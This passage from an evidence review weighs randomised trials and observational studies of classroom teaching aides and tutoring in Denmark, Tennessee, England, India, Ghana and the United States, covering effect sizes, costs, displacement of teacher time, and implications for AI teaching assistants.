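Most schools hired new people. Some received more than 250 applications, while remote schools received very few. Of the aides without a teaching degree, 29% had trained in childcare and youth work, 16% were university graduates, and 9% were student teachers. Many of the rest had finished upper secondary school and were between courses, or had worked as childcare assistants. Fewer than half had ever taught.

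In the table, the class teachers' reports of what aides did come from Andersen and colleagues. The hours and later estimates of effects come from Nielsen (2016), in *Implementation and evaluation of education policy*. The percentages are the shares of teachers who said the aide helped with a task to a high or very high degree.

| | Aide with a teaching degree | Aide without one |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per class | $25,000 | $25,000 |
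| Average lessons a week | 11.6 | 20.7 |
| Splitting the class into groups | 73% | 22% |
| Teaching the whole class | 56% | 3% |
| Working with pupils outside the classroom | 55% | 39% |
| Dealing with disruption or conflict | 53% | 31% |
| Effect on reading | 0.086 SD | 0.131 SD |
| Effect on maths | 0.058 SD | 0.043 SD |

Aides with a degree often worked as second teachers, and this changed the lessons. One described drawing up a weekly plan with the class teacher and sharing it equally. With the other aides, lessons went on much as before. The teacher explained the task, and the aide went round helping, mostly with the weakest pupils, or took a disruptive child out of the room. Some of these aides found it hard to help with the academic work. A university student who worked as an aide found it tiring to deal mainly with the weakest pupils, but thought they needed help most.

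Both kinds of aide raised reading scores, and the estimate was larger for the aides with the simpler job. The first analysis gave somewhat lower estimates than the later one, 0.06 SD for aides with a degree and 0.10 SD for those without. It used 221 schools, including those in a separate trial of coaching for teachers, while the later one used 105. The differences between the two sets of estimates are small compared with their margins of error. For aides without a degree, the later analysis puts the true effect anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.21 SD.

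Neither effect in maths was statistically significant, but aides may still have helped, because the margins of error run from slightly below zero to about 0.15 SD, a range that includes both effects found for reading. In the survey, both kinds of aide also spent less time in maths lessons (nearly two hours a week) than in Danish lessons (nearly three). About a third of aides without a degree took part in neither subject.

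### Hours, skill and who gained

Nielsen's conclusion that extra time in class mattered more than higher skills is stronger than the figures support. Dividing each reading effect by the number of weekly lessons gives 0.0074 SD per lesson for aides with a degree and 0.0063 SD for those without, so the qualified aides did slightly better per lesson. The unqualified aides had a larger total effect because they were in class nearly 80% longer. That difference in total effect could easily be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about 12% of the time if the two groups were equally effective.

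For a school with a fixed budget, the trial still gives no reason to pay more for people with a teaching degree to improve reading scores, because spending the same money on people without one gave results at least as good.

Reading effects were also larger in classes with more aide hours. In classes with at least 20 aided lessons a week, the effect was 0.16 SD for aides with a degree and 0.14 SD for those without. In classes with fewer aided lessons, it was 0.04 and 0.07 SD. But schools decided how to spread the hours, and those that concentrated them may have differed in other ways.

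Pupils with less educated parents benefited most. Where both parents had at most ten years of schooling, an aide without a degree raised reading by 0.23 SD. These pupils started 0.58 SD below the national average, so the gain would close about two-fifths of the gap. This estimate comes from a small group of 609 pupils across the whole study. The researchers found no effect from either kind of aide for pupils with at least one university-educated parent. They suggest that aides without a degree had the time to help weaker pupils.

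The gains also lasted longer for disadvantaged pupils. The first report could not use a voluntary test in the autumn after the trial, because only 42% of pupils took it. Later work followed pupils for up to 30 months, and the published paper by Andersen and colleagues reports that the effects persisted among disadvantaged pupils. An earlier working paper by Andersen and colleagues found the same pattern in reading and maths for children of parents with little education. This is encouraging, because aides who had only helped pupils finish their work would have produced little lasting gain.

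### Pupils with special educational needs

Schools hired most aides to support pupils with SEN, so a whole-class average may not show whether aides achieved their main purpose. In the first Danish results, classmates of pupils who received special education gained 0.10 to 0.13 SD in reading, but the pupils with SEN showed no clear gain. One would expect this if an aide looks after a pupil who needs a lot of attention and the teacher can concentrate on the others.

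A later analysis with more detailed records, *Effects of teachers' aides on students with special needs* (Andersen, Beuchert and Nielsen, 2025), was more favourable. It found that pupils with SEN did gain academically, but that these gains later disappeared. Extra support also increased the inclusion of pupils with SEN in ordinary classes by 7 to 8 percentage points, and they were able to stay there for the rest of compulsory schooling, long after the aide had gone. They then progressed to upper secondary education at about the same rate as similar pupils in the comparison group.

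An aide can be good value even if test scores barely change, because keeping pupils out of expensive special classes saves money. Andersen and colleagues found that the savings on special education outweighed the cost of the aides. According to *Tolærerordninger*, a 2024 briefing from TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, a children's research centre at Aarhus University, the savings cover an aide's cost as soon as one pupil who would otherwise have needed special education joins an ordinary class.

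The trial also suggests that schools cut other support within a year of receiving an aide, even though the aide was supposed to be extra. Classes that received an aide with a teaching degree became less likely to have pupils with separate support hours in ordinary lessons. Andersen and colleagues call this substitution rather than inclusion, because the pupils had been in the class all along. The finding comes from only 55 schools, and many schools had trouble filling in the questionnaire after the law changed the definition of special education.

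### The coaching arm

A third group of 39 schools received a coach instead of an aide. Coaches were teachers with special expertise in reading, maths, behaviour or developmental disorders. Each coach worked across six schools and spent about two and a half hours a week on each class, partly in lessons and partly talking with the teacher. Coaching cost 21,700 kroner per class, about a seventh as much as an aide.

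Coaching had no significant effect on average scores, but reading improved by 0.19 SD in classes where at least one pupil had a psychiatric diagnosis. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *A Test of Teacher's Aides in Classrooms* reports benefits for pupils with a diagnosis and for their classmates, although there were too few pupils with a diagnosis to draw a firm conclusion about them. Coaches may have shown teachers how to handle a specific problem. But because the researchers looked at many groups of pupils and found no significant effect overall, the large effect in this one needs confirmation from another trial.

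The coaching arm is especially relevant to AI assistants that help teachers, because in both cases the help reaches pupils mainly through the teacher. It also shows that teachers' impressions can be unreliable. When asked whether the scheme had strengthened academic results, 52% of teachers with a coach agreed to a high or very high degree, although average scores had not measurably improved. Among teachers with an aide, 74% agreed this strongly if the aide had a degree and 62% if not, yet the estimated effect on reading was greater for aides without a degree.

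Teachers with a qualified aide also reported the most relief. Of these teachers, 70% said that lessons were calmer and help came faster, and 66% said that they had more time to concentrate on academic content. Among teachers whose aide had no degree, the figures were 48% and 42%. These answers fit the fifth forecast, that staff will report relief whether or not pupils learn more. They may also reflect benefits that a reading test doesn't measure, though the trial found no overall effect on pupils' well-being.

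### What other studies of a second adult add

When the Danish trial began, there was little good evidence from outside Tennessee. Nielsen mentions a Dutch study by Leuven and others, which also found no effect from giving extra resources to schools with many disadvantaged pupils. The Danish result could therefore have been an exception.

A later review makes that less likely. *The Effects of Co-Teaching and Related Collaborative Models of Instruction on Student Achievement* (Vembye, Weiss and Hamilton Bhat, 2023) combined 76 studies from several countries. According to a summary by TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, it found that a second adult improved learning across subjects and year groups, whether that adult was an ordinary teacher, a special education teacher or someone without a teaching qualification.

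The review supports the Danish finding that a degree is not essential. But besides the usual arrangement with an aide, its co-teaching schemes include two teachers planning and teaching a lesson together, which changes how a school's staff work. A positive average over such different schemes doesn't show that an aide with no particular role will help.

### Why Tennessee and Denmark disagree

The Tennessee and Danish results differ less than they first appear to. In both trials, the only clear academic benefit was in reading, not maths. Flaws in the Tennessee trial would have shrunk any benefit, and the lower end of the Danish estimates is close to the size of effect that such a trial might miss. Still, the Danish effect appeared within one school year, while most Tennessee comparisons showed no benefit.

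The Tennessee children were younger, at about five to nine years old. Age might affect how useful general help is, because older pupils spend more time working alone, which gives an aide more chances to help without interrupting the teacher. But age can't be the whole reason for the difference in results, since aides taught young children successfully in the English trial of a structured reading course.

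The aides' hours don't explain why the effect was larger in Denmark than in Tennessee. Tennessee's aides worked full-time, and some children had one for several years. Denmark's were present for part of the week, for three-quarters of one year. More hours seemed to help within Denmark, so if hours mattered most, Tennessee should have seen the larger effect.

The aides' role is a better explanation. Andersen and colleagues describe the Tennessee aides as mainly practical help. In Denmark, 53% of teachers said aides without a degree contributed mainly academic support, and only 11% said practical support. According to the 2024 Danish briefing, these aides helped less in schools that used them for practical tasks or whole-class teaching, while aides with a degree helped most where they taught small groups. The published paper also found that aides were most effective when they shared responsibility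 for teaching.

Gerber and colleagues found that aides' duties made no difference, which counts against this explanation. But neither trial assigned tasks at random, so neither comparison is decisive. Instructional help may be useful only under certain conditions, such as when the aide has a small group and knows enough about the work. If so, a Tennessee aide who taught without preparation would have helped pupils no more than one who filed papers.

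The comparison groups matter too, but probably less. Some regular classes in Tennessee had part-time aides, and Danish comparison schools could give extra support to pupils with SEN. Both would make the measured effects too small. The Danish lottery assigned whole schools, so an aide was less likely to end up helping in a comparison class.

Teachers' experience may also have mattered, if Deal and Stone are right that aides burden inexperienced teachers. The Danish class teachers were 45 years old on average, so many probably had the experience to manage a second adult. In interviews, Danish pupils often said that their teacher had more time for them when the aide was there, although some complained that the class had become noisier. If teachers did give pupils more attention, displacement was not a serious problem in those classes. But the interviews covered only five local authorities, and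 pupils' memories are weaker evidence than a measurement of teachers' time.

The difference in roles is the most plausible explanation, perhaps together with more experienced teachers, but the evidence for it is not strong.

### How large an effect to expect

For the first forecast, these trials imply an average effect between zero and about 0.1 SD. The lower end comes from the Tennessee trial. In the Danish trial, the later reading and maths estimates average 0.07 SD for aides with a degree and 0.09 SD for aides without one.

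The effect could be somewhat larger in a single subject. The Danish reading result of 0.13 SD came from the aides whose arrival changed lessons least, which is the situation the forecast describes. This result is evidence against a strict version of the forecast, in which a helper without a planned role achieves nothing. Disadvantaged pupils may gain around 0.2 SD even when the class average rises by half as much or less.

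One AI trial with an effect of 0.13 SD in reading would therefore only match the better Danish result. Showing that AI assistants do better than aides have done would take several trials, across subjects, with effects above the forecast's threshold of 0.1 SD. The Danish aides cost about $1,200 per pupil, so an AI licence at a small fraction of that price could be good value even with a gain of only 0.02 or 0.03 SD, provided that it did not replace better teaching.

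## Randomised trials in which aides taught a set programme

A set programme changes several parts of an aide's job at once. The school chooses pupils, usually those furthest behind, and the aide teaches them one at a time or in a small group. Sessions are short and regular, and the aide learns what to do in them from training and written materials. Ideally, the sessions are also held in addition to the teacher's lessons instead of during them.

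In the earlier formula, training and materials should make a minute with the aide more valuable, and careful timetabling should reduce the share of minutes that replace the teacher. Most trials test the whole package, so they can't separate these causes. Trials in India and Ghana come closer. The Indian trial allows a comparison of the pupils an aide took out of class with those who stayed behind, and the Ghanaian trial compares the same lessons during and after school.

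### English programmes and the attempt to change whole schools

Much of the English evidence comes from the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the charity that publishes the guidance on aides described earlier. According to Tes' *Teaching assistants do make a difference*, the EEF's chief executive saw "promising ways" to use aides in two of its first six randomised trials, one of which tested a programme from the organisation Catch Up.

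Two later trials tested the Nuffield Early Language Intervention and REACH, programmes in which aides taught pupils struggling with literacy. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Six of the best* reports more than three months of extra progress for both. But Schools Week's *EEF use teaching assistants for small groups not as substitute teachers* reports up to two months for the Nuffield programme, which ran in 34 schools and nurseries, and four to six months for REACH.

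The EEF highlighted these results partly because many other attempts to improve teaching had disappointed. That is a reason for some caution, because when a funder runs many trials and highlights the best results, some of them are probably partly due to chance, and a second trial will tend to find smaller effects.

Another EEF trial tested 1stClass@Number, in which trained aides taught groups of four six- and seven-year-olds who were behind in maths. According to Edge Hill University, which managed the trial, 65 comparison schools continued their usual support for this age group. To give these schools a reason to stay in the trial without affecting the comparison, they were offered training in a different programme for older pupils, whose results did not count. Edge Hill considers the result further support for having aides teach structured programmes, though it also supplied the training.

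None of these programmes changed what aides did in the rest of their week. Maximising the Impact of Teaching Assistants (MITA) tried to improve how a whole school used its aides. English researchers had found that pupils with more support from aides made less progress, and RAND Europe's *RCT evaluates the Maximising the Impact of Teaching Assistants programme* presents better preparation and deployment as a possible remedy. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *A randomised controlled trial of the 'Maximising the Impact of Teaching Assistants'*, lists goals that included better use of aides and changes in practice as well as higher attainment.

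The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maximising the Impact of Teaching Assistants* (MITA) reports on a trial with about 13,100 pupils in 128 primary schools and similar settings. Pupils in MITA schools made no additional progress in reading, and neither did those on free school meals. The Foundation rates the reliability of this result four out of five. For MITA to raise reading scores, school leaders had to change the aides' jobs, teachers and aides had to change what they did in lessons, and these changes had to improve reading enough to show up in a test. A programme in which an aide teaches four children from a lesson plan has fewer steps that can fail.

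The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) first published its guidance on teaching assistants in 2015 and updated it in 2021, according to *EEF launches updated guidance to help schools deploy their teaching assistants*. The current version, a later update, draws on a review of 52 studies. In its summary of recommendations, the EEF supports structured programmes and also advises aides to let pupils try a task before stepping in and to withdraw help over time. This second piece of advice is sensible and might prevent pupils from relying on the aide. But trials provide better support for structured programmes than for changing what aides do in ordinary lessons.

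### India: two hours a day with a balsakhi

Some of the largest gains come from a programme in India that took pupils away from their teacher for half the school day. Banerjee, Cole and colleagues tested it in Mumbai and Vadodara (*Remedying Education*, 2007). An organisation called Pratham hired young women from the local community to teach children who had reached third or fourth grade without mastering basic reading and arithmetic. Each woman, known as a balsakhi or "child's friend", had finished secondary school and received two weeks of training and a standard curriculum. She taught about 15 to 20 children at a time for two hours of the roughly four-hour school day, often outdoors or in a hallway.

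In Vadodara, a lottery gave half the schools a balsakhi for third grade and the other half a balsakhi for fourth grade. The next year, the two groups of schools swapped grades. Third-graders in one group could therefore serve as the comparison group for third-graders in the other. Mumbai had a similar design.

In the grades with a balsakhi, average scores rose by 0.14 SD in the first year and 0.28 SD in the second. These averages include the many children who never worked with her. The researchers estimate that the children she taught gained about 0.6 SD in the second year, and found no clear effect on the classmates who stayed with the teacher.

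Teachers in the comparison schools were unwilling to name the children they would have sent to a balsakhi, so the researchers could not directly compare the children who were sent with their counterparts. They instead grouped children by their scores before the programme began. In Vadodara, teachers sent 45% of the weakest third to the balsakhi, 34% of the middle third and 16% of the top third. The gains in these thirds were 0.43, 0.34 and 0.22 SD. Gains were larger where more children worked with the balsakhi, as one would expect if she was responsible for them.

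This method assumes that staying behind in a smaller class helps weak and strong pupils equally. If it helps weak pupils more, the method attributes part of the smaller class's effect to the balsakhi. A second method, which compared children just above and just below the cut-off for the bottom twenty in each class, produced an even larger estimate for the children she taught.

A large effect on a minority of children can look modest in a class average. In Vadodara, the 31% of children who worked with the balsakhi gained an estimated 0.61 SD more than their classmates, which comes to 0.19 SD when averaged over all children. Adding the estimated 0.13 SD for being in a class with a balsakhi gives 0.32 SD, close to the measured average of 0.33 SD. However, the 0.13 SD could easily be due to chance, and the corresponding estimate for Mumbai was slightly negative.

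For these children, almost every minute with the balsakhi replaced a minute with a qualified teacher. This displacement harms a pupil only if the teacher's lesson was worth something to that pupil. Only about a fifth of third-graders in Vadodara could do first-grade maths, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that teachers who followed the official curriculum may have been completely ineffective for children so far behind. They also suggest that the children had more in common with a young woman from their own neighbourhood than with their teacher.

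It is more surprising that the classmates did not clearly benefit. For half the day, 15 to 20 pupils, including many of the weakest, left their class, so the teacher could have given the others more attention or taught faster. The margin of error runs from −0.08 to 0.19 SD, so the benefit could have been as large as other studies have found from smaller classes. But there is no sign that the time the balsakhi freed for teachers reliably led to more learning.

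Most of the gains faded after the programme ended. A year later in Vadodara, the average lead across all pupils had shrunk to 0.04 SD, too small to distinguish from zero, though the weakest third were still about 0.10 SD ahead. In Mumbai, children who had a balsakhi for two years in a row were 0.41 SD ahead at the end, so gains could build up while the teaching continued.

### An aide compared with a computer

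The same study also tested computers, making it a rare direct comparison of an aide and a machine. The state government had given each municipal primary school in Vadodara four computers, but the schools hardly used them for young children. Pratham provided maths games that adjusted to each child's level. Fourth-graders played them in pairs for two hours a week, one during class and one before or after school.

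In 2002–03, separate lotteries decided which fourth-grade classes had a balsakhi and which had the maths games, so some had both. The table's first two columns come from Banerjee and colleagues, and the third combines their estimates and adds the two costs.

| Vadodara, fourth grade | Balsakhi only | Computer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on maths | 0.37 SD | 0.41 SD | 0.64 SD |
| Effect on language | 0.23 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.23 SD |
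| Effect on total score | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.47 SD |
| Yearly cost per pupil | $2.25 | $15.18 | $17.43 |

In maths, the computer did about as well as the balsakhi. The balsakhi also raised language scores, which the computer could not be expected to do because its games covered only maths. No difference between the two in maths or total score was statistically significant.

Children who went to the balsakhi spent about ten hours a week with her, assuming a five-day week. Averaged over the whole grade, that is about three hours per child, or about an hour and a half of maths if she divided her time equally between subjects. The computer gave every child two hours of maths a week. The gain in maths per hour was therefore roughly similar for the two methods, but the computer spread it more evenly across pupils. The weakest third gained 0.43 SD in maths from the computer games and the strongest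 third gained 0.27 SD.

Pratham also hired local instructors to help children use the computers. After five days of training, the instructors steered children towards games of the right difficulty and explained what each game required, but did not teach any maths. The trial therefore shows that good practice software with an adult in the room can match an aide in one subject. It is weaker evidence about software that children use alone.

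The computer maths games raised scores by 0.35 SD in their first year and 0.47 SD in their second. A year after the first group stopped using them, its lead in maths had fallen to 0.09 SD, so their effect faded about as much as that of the aides.

Banerjee and colleagues calculate that expanding the balsakhi programme would be five to seven times as cost-effective as expanding the computer programme. A balsakhi earned only $10 to $15 a month, while the computers were expensive. In rich countries today, by contrast, an aide's salary costs far more than a software licence.

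### Ghana: the same assistants in different jobs

A national trial in Ghana shows how much an assistant's effect depends on the job they are given. *Experimental Evidence on Four Policies to Increase Learning at Scale* (Duflo, Kiessel and Lucas, 2024) reports on the trial, which assigned 500 schools by lottery to one of four programmes or to a comparison group. Three of the programmes used assistants from a youth employment scheme. Most were local secondary school graduates, and they were paid $80 to $100 a month, often late. Government staff ran everything, including the training, with only four regional coordinators for the 400 schools in the programmes.

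Each of the four programmes called for one hour a day, four days a week. In two, assistants taught basic reading and arithmetic to children who were behind, either during the school day or after it. In the third, the assistant taught the ordinary curriculum to half of the class, picked more or less arbitrarily, while the teacher taught the other half. In the fourth, which had no assistant, teachers regrouped pupils by level for the hour.

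One column of the table shows how often inspectors on unannounced visits found the groups meeting as planned. The next column gives the effect after about two years, averaged over all pupils tested. The last gives the effect on an older group of children one year after they left the programme.

| Programme | Groups meeting | Effect after two years | Effect a year after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
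| Assistant, basic skills, during school | 32% | 0.14 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Assistant, basic skills, after school | 40% | 0.15 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Assistant, half the class, ordinary curriculum | 26% | 0.08 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Teachers, groups by level | 6% | 0.08 SD | 0.01 SD |

The first two rows give a fairly direct test of displacement. The assistants had the same training, materials and kind of lesson, but one group of pupils missed an hour of class for it and the other stayed an extra hour. Both groups of pupils gained almost the same amount. Missing class apparently harmed these children little, as in India, and probably for the same reason. At the start of the study, 94% of third-graders could not read a third-grade text, and teachers felt pressure to cover the curriculum anyway. The children who stayed in class also had a smaller and more even group for that hour, which may have offset part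 of any loss.

The results also depended on what the assistant taught. On questions about basic skills, pupils gained about twice as much from the after-school lessons as from the split class, although only the early results clearly rule out chance. In the later test of older children, those from the split class did well, perhaps because it had prepared them for the next year's work.

All these effects come from programmes that ran less than half the time. Dividing an effect by the share of the time the programme ran, as was done earlier to find the effect on users, gives a rough idea of what full delivery might achieve. For the lessons during school, 0.14 SD divided by 0.32 is about 0.45 SD. This assumes that every session is worth the same and that the programme helped only through its sessions. For the teachers' programme, the result is well over 1 SD, which is not believable. Duflo and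 colleagues found that teachers in those schools also spent more time in the classroom and used more materials, so pupils probably benefited from better ordinary lessons.

Schools also diverted the assistants to cover for absent teachers, more often when the assistant's job resembled the teacher's. Assistants who taught half the class covered for an absent teacher about 20% of the time they were present. Those who gave basic lessons during school did so about half as often, and those who worked after school almost never did.

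Assistants also became less reliable over time. Their groups met on about 45% of visits at first, but less often later, when late pay was more of a problem. When Ghana's education ministry decided to expand one of the programmes to 10,000 schools in 2021, it chose the one without assistants because it wanted to use staff already in the schools. Duflo and colleagues estimate that at a similar scale, the teachers' programme would cost $21 per pupil and the assistants' basic lessons $39.

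Ganimian and colleagues found that adding a worker to preschool centres in Tamil Nadu, India, doubled teaching time and raised test scores. They also found less stunting and severe malnutrition among the children who stayed enrolled. The centres provide nutrition as well as teaching, so the extra worker may have allowed staff to do both jobs properly.

### When the sessions don't happen

Two American trials had most of the features that schools associate with success, and neither raised average scores. In *Beyond the One-Teacher Model*, Huffaker, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with a large urban school district on the East Coast where almost every kindergarten class already had an aide. The district asked these aides to tutor pupils who were behind, using structured materials, so it would not have to recruit anyone.

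The reading programme began in 13 schools in 2022, with about 290 pupils in kindergarten and first grade. Aides were meant to tutor each chosen child one-to-one for 15 minutes every day, and they received weekly coaching. The maths programme followed a year later, with over 1,000 kindergarten pupils in 37 schools. Its 20-minute sessions took place in small groups three times a week. The pupils who received tutoring were chosen at random from those eligible in each class. In both trials, the average effect was below 0.05 SD and indistinguishable from zero.

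Pupils received far less tutoring than planned. In reading, they averaged 42 sessions out of a target of 140, or about ten and a half hours in the year. In maths, they averaged 18 out of 50, or six hours. A child in the balsakhi programme was supposed to spend that much time with the aide in about a week.

The maths trial gives some evidence that more sessions would have helped. In the four schools where pupils received at least 80% of the programme, those assigned to tutoring gained 0.28 SD. The comparison within each school is fair because pupils were assigned to tutoring at random. However, schools were not randomly chosen to deliver more sessions, and those that did may also have been better at tutoring. The four schools belonged to a group of higher-delivery schools that had more pupils with frequent absences than the rest, so they were not simply the schools with the easiest pupils.

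Teachers in some schools may never have agreed to take part, because administrators signed up without consulting them. Aides reported an average of about four main duties. At schools that delivered more of the maths programme, three-quarters of the aides who answered a survey called individual teaching their primary role, compared with half at the other schools. Few aides replied, so this is weak evidence. One successful school set aside time every day for the aide and the teacher to plan together.

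In the reading programme, more sessions did not seem to help. Every child started at the first lesson and followed the same sequence, whatever they already knew, and the programme did not finish introducing the basic sounds of English until its second half. Many children never got that far. The weakest readers seem to have benefited, while stronger ones did slightly worse than similar pupils without a tutor. The maths programme tested children regularly and let aides adapt the lessons. A script can make up for an aide's limited training, but it can also stop the aide from skipping what a child already knows. Some AI assistants that prompt human tutors are an attempt to provide the support of a script while still letting the tutor adapt the lesson.

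The maths result also shows how a programme can weaken as it spreads. Smaller trials in other districts had found benefits. This district kept most of the design but dropped the one-to-one coaching for aides to save money, so their only training was two workshops.

### Who tutors, and how many pupils

In a review of tutoring trials, programmes taught by teachers or aides had larger average effects than those taught by volunteers or parents. Huffaker and colleagues cite this earlier review to support the view that aides cost less than teachers and are probably more effective than volunteers.

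This ranking compares different programmes rather than different tutors in the same programme, and a school that pays its tutors may also train them more and insist that they turn up. In the Danish trial, aides with a teaching degree had no clear advantage over those without one, though the two groups did rather different jobs. Aides are therefore probably good enough to teach a well-designed programme, but it is unclear how much schools would gain by using teachers.

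Tutoring has much smaller average effects in programmes with more pupils. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomised trials of tutoring by people, including teachers, aides, volunteers and other pupils, and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. The results most relevant to a large school system come from American programmes assessed with independent standardised tests. Among these, the average effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more.

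Part of this decline may come from how researchers calculate effects. Suppose tutoring raises reading scores by 3 points. If scores among all pupils have an SD of 15, the effect is 0.2 SD. A small trial that includes only weak readers might have an SD of 10, because their scores are more alike, and the same 3 points would then be 0.3 SD. The larger programme would look less effective even though each pupil had learned just as much.

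But some of the decline is probably real. Kraft and colleagues found that larger programmes had more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and that recent studies often report poorer delivery at scale. As a programme expands, it may also reach pupils who have less to gain. The evidence was mixed on whether researchers had left disappointing small trials unpublished. Programmes that combined several recommended features lost less of their effect, so the decline is not inevitable.

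An effect of 0.16 SD is still useful. It is slightly larger than the best Danish result for general classroom help, and it comes from programmes that reach many pupils. But it is an average across all kinds of human tutor, and a programme taught by aides can have a much smaller effect, as Huffaker and colleagues' trials show.

### Which conditions matter

The best-supported condition is that the teaching matches what the pupil can already do. Evidence for it comes from both India and Ghana, and from the computer games as well as the aides' lessons. The contrast between the two American programmes also suggests this, although it rests on one small reading trial and on comparisons the researchers made after finding no overall effect.

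Regular sessions matter too, but the trials provide less evidence on how many are enough. Ghana's pupils gained although their groups met on only about a third of visits, while American pupils who received about a third of their maths sessions did not. Ghana's sessions were three times as long, and its pupils were further behind. Schools can protect the time set aside for sessions. Ghana's after-school assistants did their assigned work more consistently than the other assistants, partly because nobody needed them to cover a class then.

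Nearly every successful programme trained its aides and gave them materials, so these trials can't show whether both are necessary. In Ghana's programme, only 12% of schools had received the materials by the start of the second school year, yet pupils were already 0.08 SD ahead that November. This is weak evidence that training and a clear task were enough to start with.

Extra time on top of lessons is less essential than the second forecast implied. In India and Ghana, pupils gained even when they missed class. Applying this to schools where weak pupils do learn something from their teacher would be risky, and neither trial shows how much class they could miss before it hurt them. The evidence for giving aides and teachers planning time is even weaker, since the direct evidence here comes from one American school.

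The forecast that a set programme will work, but less well at scale, therefore holds only if pupils receive a good share of the programme. If they do, it is reasonable to expect an average effect of 0.15 to 0.2 SD from a large programme with human tutors. An AI tutor can offer every session on time, but pupils still have to attend, and in the Indian computer rooms an adult was there to make sure they did.

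## Classroom observation of how aides are used

Trials measure how adding an aide affects test scores, but they provide much less evidence about why general classroom help so often achieves little. The best evidence on the reasons comes from the Deployment and Impact of Support Staff (DISS) project. Researchers from London's Institute of Education sat in ordinary classrooms in England and Wales, noted who was talking to whom, and recorded some of the conversations. They also reported that pupils who had more support from aides made less progress than similar pupils who had less support.

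The British and Welsh governments put £1.3 million into the project between January 2004 and April 2009, according to *Teaching assistants*, University College London's account of the project's influence. The team tracked 8,200 pupils in 153 schools, observed nearly 700 pupils and more than 100 aides, interviewed more than 590 staff and pupils, and surveyed over 4,000 teachers. Because schools, not researchers, decided which pupils had an aide, the project gives a better picture of normal practice than a trial does, but weaker evidence about cause and effect.

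### How much less progress supported pupils made

*Deployment and Impact of Support Staff in Schools* (Blatchford, Bassett and colleagues, 2009), the project's final report, gives the main results. Teachers estimated how much of the time each pupil had extra support in English lessons, in or out of the classroom. The researchers then compared pupils' end-of-year scores. They adjusted for earlier score, SEN status, sex, ethnic group and eligibility for free school meals, and in some analyses also for age, neighbourhood deprivation and whether English was an additional language.

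The table shows how many National Curriculum points pupils with support for more than half the time were behind those with the least support. Six points made one level, and two made a "sublevel", the smallest step schools normally reported. The comparison group had support for up to 10% of the time in 2005–06 and none in 2007–08. An asterisk means that the amount of support had no statistically significant link with progress in that subject.

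| Year group | English | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06: Year 1 (age 5–6) | −2.8 | −2.3 | −2.1* |
| 2005–06: Year 3 (age 7–8) | −3.8 | −3.5 | −1.4* |
| 2005–06: Year 7 (age 11–12) | −4.2 | −3.0 | −2.6* |
| 2007–08: Year 2 (age 6–7) | −2.9 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| 2007–08: Year 6 (age 10–11) | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| 2007–08: Year 9 (age 13–14) | −1.7 | −1.5 | −2.3 |

The project also studied Year 10, using predicted GCSE grades as the scores. In English, teachers predicted grades about one grade lower for the most supported pupils with SEN than for the least supported, and 2.6 grades lower among pupils without SEN. Support had no clear link to predicted grades in maths or science. Across all seven year groups, *The true value of teaching assistants*, by Blatchford, Russell and Webster, reports 16 negative results out of 21 and no positive ones.

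The comparison needed an estimate of each pupil's support, and the final report lists only about 4,700 pupils who had one, not the 8,200 usually cited for this finding. The second cohort provides better evidence than the first because its end-of-year scores, from 2007–08, came from national assessments, while most of the 2005–06 scores were teachers' own assessments. The gaps in English and maths were mostly smaller in the second cohort, at between half a sublevel and one and a half sublevels.

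### What teachers gained

Aides made classrooms calmer, according to a research brief published in 2008 by the DCSF, then England's education ministry. In 2005–06, researchers recorded 34,420 ten-second observations of 686 pupils. When an aide was present, adults spent less time dealing with bad behaviour and pupils were more often on task. In secondary schools, adults also spent more time teaching.

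In the final report, about two-thirds of teachers said that the support staff they worked with had reduced their stress, and a similar share said that support staff had increased their job satisfaction. Half reported a lower workload. A minority said that their workload had grown, usually because they now had to plan for someone else.

These percentages are rough. Only 16% of the teachers who received the 2006 questionnaire returned it, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. The ministry's brief gave figures of 77% for lower stress and 59% for lower workload, both higher than those in the final report. The questions also covered office staff and technicians, and the people who had taken over teachers' clerical work were mainly office staff. Even so, many teachers reported relief at a time when the pupils with the most support showed no sign of learning more, as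 the fifth forecast predicts.

### Less contact with the teacher

At first sight, supported pupils seemed to benefit from having an aide. They were six times as likely to be the focus of an aide's attention as of a teacher's. They also had longer conversations with aides and took a more active part in them, whereas with the teacher they usually listened along with other pupils.

But the extra attention came only from the aide. When an aide was present, pupils had less contact with their teacher in both primary and secondary schools, and secondary teachers also gave them less individual attention. The pupils with the greatest needs had the most contact with aides and the least with teachers. Blatchford and colleagues conclude that aides provided "alternative, rather than additional, support".

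In the earlier formula, this means that *s*, the share of the helper's time that replaces the teacher, was above zero, though the project did not estimate its size. Part of the drop may have another cause, because schools may have sent aides to lessons in which teachers would have had less time for individuals anyway.

A second round of observations, in 2007–08, showed how differently teachers and aides worked. The table gives the share of five-minute observations spent on each activity when the teacher or aide was working with pupils. It excludes the time aides spent listening to the teacher.

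| | Primary teacher | Primary aide | Secondary teacher | Secondary aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one pupil | 2% | 19% | 11% | 63% |
| With a group | 9% | 67% | 8% | 18% |
| Moving round the class | 23% | 7% | 28% | 19% |
| Leading the whole class | 67% | 7% | 52% | 0% |

Aides gave most of this time to low-attaining pupils and those with SEN, who accounted for 70% of the observations in primary schools and 88% in secondary schools. They almost never worked with average or strong pupils alone.

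Pupils could lose contact with the teacher when they worked with an aide outside the classroom. Aides spent about a third of their time there, often running reading or maths sessions. Some secondary pupils missed French or geography for these sessions, and one aide said that pupils were responsible for catching up but many didn't. In primary schools, pupils often missed the class's English or maths lesson for a session on the same subject with an aide. Groups sometimes worked just outside the classroom door, but the teacher rarely came out to check on them, probably because that meant leaving the rest of the class unsupervised.

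Pupils who stayed in the room could also be cut off from the teacher. Teachers often walked past the table where an aide was sitting without stopping. In primary schools, aides spent 37% of their classroom time listening to the teacher while explaining things to the pupils beside them, so those pupils had two adults talking to them at once.

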